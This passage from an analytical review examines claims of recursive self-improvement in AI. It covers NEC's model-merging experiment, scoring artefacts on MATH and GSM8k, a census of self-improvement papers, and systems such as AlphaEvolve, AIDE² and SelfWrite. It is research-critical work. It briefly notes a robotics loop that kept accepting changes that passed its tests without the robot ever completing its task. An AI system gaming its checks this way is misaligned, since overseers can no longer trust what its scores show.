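A difference in format could explain much of this. OpenChat tested its model in chat mode, with special markers separating the user's message from the reply. The NEC team used the default prompts of lm-evaluation-harness, a testing program from the research group EleutherAI. The program's guide to the benchmark, *MATH*, lists one version that accepts a variable number of solved examples and another with a fixed set of four. The NEC team doesn't name the version it used, but it gave the model five examples,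 which fits the variable version better.

That version had a strict rule for finding the answer. fzyzcjy (2024), in *Hendrycks Math extraction rule seems too strict*, a bug report by a user of the program, quoted the code. The rule extracts everything between the first and last dollar signs in the response, or the entire response if there are fewer than two. Dollar signs mark formulas in the typesetting language LaTeX. If a response works through several formulas before giving the correct answer, the program can mark it wrong because it extracts the reasoning along with the answer. The program can also mark a response wrong if it puts the correct answer in a box but uses different formula markers. One of the program's maintainers replied that the rule followed the original benchmark's code and invited users to add a more flexible one.

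Marking errors of this kind can be large. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that when Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, re-marked 3,751 of them with a better answer checker, scores on the hardest MATH problems rose by 4.66 points on average. The Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and the DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled because the old checker could not read their boxed answers. The leaderboard used a different extraction rule from the one in the bug report, so its results show how much format can matter but do not establish what happened in the NEC experiment.

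The NEC scores are also easier to explain by a change in how the merged model wrote its answers than by an almost total loss of mathematical ability. With the new candidates, the merge from J and K solved 78.1% of the GSM8k problems but only 0.06% of the MATH problems, about three out of 4,400. MATH is much harder, but it includes prealgebra, and a model this good at multi-step word problems should get more than three right. When the candidates changed, Algorithm I's MATH score fell from 8.50% to 0.08%, while its GSM8k score stayed at 69.48%.

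Part of the rise from 0.5% to 8.5% may therefore reflect answers that the program could read rather than better mathematics, but this remains a hypothesis. The seed model may also have solved fewer problems without its usual chat format, and merging may have helped solve some of them. Marking the saved responses again with a flexible checker would mostly settle the question.

GSM8k scores also depend on the test set-up, though less so. OpenChat reports 77.3% for the seed model in chat mode, but a public leaderboard result on the same page is 65.96%, and the NEC team measured 70.1%. OpenHermes scored 73.5% in OpenChat's table and 60.1% in the NEC test. OpenChat attributes another model's 5.1% to a failure to follow instructions given through solved examples. BioMistral's 0.0% may have a similar cause, since *Adding Evaluation Results*, a page of leaderboard scores for a merged version of that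 model, lists 15.01%.

These scores come from different set-ups, so small differences between them mean little. But the best merge of the original candidates scored 76.1%, below the 77.3% that OpenChat reported for the seed model before any merging. The NEC researchers measured an improvement under one way of asking the questions and did not test whether it holds in the chat format the seed model was trained for.

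## Tests of recursive self-improvement in 2025 and 2026

Self-Developing counts as recursive only if training made the algorithm factory better at writing merging functions, so that later rounds found improvements the first had missed. It could produce a better model without this. Ishibashi and colleagues cite the best test score from each round and the spread of development scores within each round as evidence that the factory did improve.

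### Results by round

| | GSM8k | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 70.1% | 0.5% |
| Best model from round 1 | 75.8% | 7.0% |
| Best model from round 2 | 76.0% | 7.5% |
| Best model from round 3 | 76.1% | 8.5% |

Most of the gain on GSM8k, 5.7 of 6.0 points, came in round 1, before the factory had any training in writing merging functions. The later rounds added 0.3 points, or about four problems out of 1,220, which is well within the sampling error of about 1.2 points.

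On MATH, the later rounds added 1.5 points, or about 66 problems. That is roughly 2.6 standard errors if the errors are independent, so the round 3 model was probably better than the round 1 model under this marking. But 6.5 points of the 8.0-point gain came before any training.

The change in the distribution of scores is better evidence that the factory learned. Most functions in the first round scored poorly on the development sets, and the share of high-scoring functions grew during training. DPO should produce this shift, but the average score can rise without the best score rising. The filter removed duplicates but let through functions that compute nearly the same merge in different code, as the top GSM8k functions do, so a factory could raise its average by rewriting one good merge many times.

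### The fixed starting model

In many self-improving systems the improver changes along with the system it works on, which makes it hard to tell whether the improver got better. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two systems that both score zero. Any improver can add 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second. If an early improver works on the first system and a later improver works on the second, the later one looks much better even though the two are equally good. A same-start comparison avoids this by giving both improvers the same system and budget.

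Self-Developing comes close to a same-start comparison because the factories of all three rounds wrote functions for the same seed model and the same candidates. Three things weaken it:

- The sampling temperature fell from round to round, which could change the share of good functions without any training.
- The main text reports no control in which the untrained factory kept writing. Another 3,000 functions from the untrained factory might also have included one that scored 76.1%.
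- The main text reports no repeat of the whole search, so nobody can tell how much the best score varies from one search to the next.

Always starting from the original seed model also limits the recursion. Ishibashi and colleagues did this because they had trained the factory specifically to improve that model. Merging into the latest model instead would have looked more recursive but achieved little with the same three candidates.

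Running algorithm A repeatedly would move the model toward Abel, which scored lower on GSM8k than the original seed model. In the layers it merges, A produces a model that is about 75% seed and 25% Abel. If A ran again with that model as the new seed, the result would be about 56% seed and 44% Abel, and a third run would give 42% and 58%. The first round could have reached any of these mixtures directly with a different coefficient. Function F, which adds 42% of Abel's task vector, scored slightly below A.

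Merging again from a model that is already a weighted sum of the three task vectors only gives another weighted sum of them. A loop built on such merges therefore needs new candidate models to keep improving, and someone has to train them.

### Five claims about self-improvement

Chen and colleagues distinguish five claims that papers on recursive self-improvement tend to conflate. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence, and the NEC experiment supports some of them much better than others.

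| Claim | Evidence needed | NEC experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Better product: the final system beats the initial one | Scores on problems that played no part in the search | Separate test set; GSM8k rose from 70.1% to 76.1% |
| Accumulation: performance rises over the rounds | Independent scores for each round | Test scores for each round; small rises after round 1 |
| Repeatability: the loop works when run again | At least two full runs with independent scores | No repeat in the main text |
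| Better improver: a later improver produces better results than an earlier one | A same-start comparison | Same seed model, but different temperatures and one search per benchmark |
| Compounding: the improver's advantage keeps growing | Repeated same-start comparisons | None |

Chen and colleagues then counted how often researchers provide this evidence. They searched for preprints posted up to 17 October 2026 with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. Of the 173 they found, 106 had appeared since 1 September. They judged that 114 described a working improvement loop with an experiment, and 90 of those called their own system recursive self-improvement.

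About 60% of the 90 papers tested the final system on tasks that the researchers had not used for any selection, but only 22% reported independent scores from two or more runs of the full loop. Twenty-six papers claimed to have produced a better improver. Twenty-three of these made a related comparison, and all but one of them found that the proposed method did better. Only four compared improvers from the same starting point with matched budgets.

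One of the four was STOP, which had mixed results. Another was MetaRSI, which improved one copy of a released system with the original improver and a second copy with an updated improver. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

The census classes the NEC paper as a same-start comparison that favoured the later factories but did not state a matched budget, so the paper is not among the four. Each factory wrote the same number of functions, but the number that ran and received a score varied. "Better" is also a generous description of the GSM8k result, where the later factories gained about four problems.

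An AI assistant did most of the coding for the census and made many mistakes. When a human coder independently read a random sample of 30 papers, the two disagreed 177 times, and a third reader agreed with the human on 174 of them. The main finding still held in the corrected sample, where the share of self-described recursive systems with independently scored repeat runs was even lower, at 14%. A second coder also checked all the comparisons between improvers without seeing the first set of codes.

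### Later systems

In the NEC team's next project, *LaMDAgent* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o chose a sequence of steps for improving Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Each step either trained a model on one of the available datasets or merged two models with TIES. Later steps could use the resulting model, and GPT-4o wrote itself notes on what had worked.

In the first experiment, the best model averaged 52.7% on arithmetic, common-sense and trivia questions when both training and merging were available, and 39.8% with merging alone. Choosing randomly between training and merging gave 50.8%, so access to training mattered much more than GPT-4o's choices.

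In a second experiment, the score for using software tools rose from 41.0% to 50.0%, with no loss in conversation quality. Yano and colleagues describe no separate test set for this experiment. The winning model's score during the search, 0.655, is exactly the average of its two reported final scores. The gain was therefore probably measured on the same problems that guided the search, and it may be somewhat inflated.

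LaMDAgent did not use a fixed starting model, but it also did not train the improver, GPT-4o. The small model that GPT-4o was building had no part in choosing the next step.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a coding agent in which Gemini models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the best ones go into later prompts. One of its programs sped up a matrix-multiplication routine by 23%. Gemini's training uses that routine, so the agent cut the total training time of its own underlying model by 1%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for designing TPUs, Google's AI chips.

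*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a 2026 survey, calls Gemini's speed-up of its own training the clearest example of AI output feeding back into AI development. The survey also cautions that much apparent self-improvement happens in the software around a model and not in the model itself. Cheaper training is valuable at Google's scale, but it does not make Gemini better at finding the next speed-up. Google DeepMind did not compare how well earlier and later versions of Gemini find such improvements.

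AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, changes the software around the model. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent rewrite the code that controls which ideas a second agent pursues and how much of its history it reads. They then graded the second agent on machine-learning and programming tasks. In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

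The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of progress. In Chen and colleagues' null loop, 99 useless proposals would produce an average of 4.2 acceptances. Weco's three runs accepted seven, two and four rewrites, an average of 4.3. The tests on four outside benchmarks are much more convincing. The final agent matched or beat the human-made one on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the search.

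Some of the new code was useful, such as a change that replaced the agent's full history with a short summary, but some of it, like parts of the NEC functions, did nothing. One rule was supposed to avoid picking solutions that had scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed it on the outside benchmarks, they found it had never changed which solution was picked.

In Weco's main run, the human-made agent proposed all the rewrites while the agent being improved changed, the reverse of NEC's design. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a separate comparison, which they call an ignition test. The human-made agent and an agent discovered halfway through the main run both tried to improve the same starting code, with three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the human-made one. The discovered agent seemed to reach that level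 faster, in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

SelfWrite comes closest to the loop that the NEC experiment did not complete, because the edited model writes the next edit. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, cite the NEC paper as an example of programs that change weights without gradient-based training but are always applied to a fixed base model.

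In each generation, the current model, initially Qwen3.8-27B, answers 500 new mathematics problems four times each. It can then read its answers and inspect its weights and internal activity. In eight separate sessions, it writes programs that make small changes to its weights. A typical method, suggested in the prompt, compares a layer's activity on right and wrong answers and weakens the direction that distinguishes them. The researchers score each edit on 500 hidden problems and keep the best one if it beats the current model.

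| Generation | Accuracy on the hidden selection problems | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.95% | |
| 1 | 75.15% | +1.20 |
| 2 | 75.65% | +0.50 |
| 3 | 75.75% | +0.10 |
| 4 | 76.45% | +0.70 |
| 5 | 76.45% | no edit accepted |

On a separate test set, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts rose from 82.6% to 84.8%. Accuracy rose more, by 2.50 points, on the problems used to select the edits, as expected if some of the winning edits were partly lucky. The third edit added only two correct answers out of 2,000.

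Zhang and Li conclude that the edited model "keeps writing useful edits", but the fifth generation produced none that beat the current model. They do not report repeating the search or comparing editors that start from the same model. Later editors could also read the results of all earlier attempts, so generation 4 might have succeeded because of better notes rather than a better editor. Having the original model write edits for the generation 3 model, with the same notes, would help separate these explanations.

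### The argument over compounding gains

These experiments bear on a disagreement about whether AI systems that do AI research will speed up their own progress. In ordinary research, each advance tends to take more resources than the last. Srikanth and colleagues argue that agents that make research more efficient could counter this trend. They hypothesize that returns will accelerate only if each discovered agent is better at driving the loop than the agent that discovered it. Google DeepMind is more confident, predicting in its 2026 review of AlphaEvolve that the next breakthroughs would come from algorithms that "can learn, evolve and optimize themselves".

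The disagreement is partly about *r*, the ratio of each round's gain to the gain of the round before. If *r* stays at 0.5, the gains from an unlimited number of rounds add up to only twice the first gain. If *r* stays above 1, the gains keep growing until something else, such as a shortage of computing power, stops them.

Sceptics can point to several loops whose gains shrank quickly. Chen and colleagues describe ECG-RSI, a system for interpreting heart recordings, which gained 13.07 points on outside benchmarks in the first round, 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third. In a robotics project, the loop kept accepting changes that passed its tests, but the robot never completed the target task in 123 rounds. People also had to make about two repairs to the surrounding software for every change the loop accepted.

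A system near the top of a benchmark has little left to gain, even from an excellent improver. Ordinary scores therefore cannot show whether gains are shrinking because of this limit or because the improver is weak. This weakens the sceptics' examples, but it is not evidence of compounding, which would have to come from repeated comparisons of improvers that start from the same point.

Another obstacle is the work of setting up a problem so that a program can search for solutions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The researchers found the method promising for problems that can be reduced to one or a few numbers, but building and refining a suitable test environment took a lot of work. Late in the search, AlphaEvolve wrote comments about obscure ideas such as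 "Holographic Attention", probably because a prompt had asked for crazy suggestions. In this project and the NEC experiment, impressive descriptions were a poor guide to what the code did.

Model merging avoids most of these difficulties because other people have already trained the candidates and a computer can score the results. The NEC result therefore gives optimists an example of a small model finding useful settings when it can make thousands of attempts that each take little compute. It gives little guidance about research in which each attempt requires a compute-intensive training run, or in which someone must first decide what to measure. The small gain after round 1 is not strong evidence for the sceptics either, because gains from searching among fixed candidates can compound only a little, however good the improver becomes.

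Merging would, however, be a good way to run the missing comparison. Srikanth and colleagues found it too expensive to repeat their ignition test enough times to get a clear answer. With a 7-billion-parameter model, researchers could have the untrained factory and the round 3 factory each write 3,000 functions at the same temperature, for the same new candidates, and repeat the experiment several times. If the trained factory's best functions still scored higher on a fresh test set, that would be good evidence that training had made it better at improving merges.
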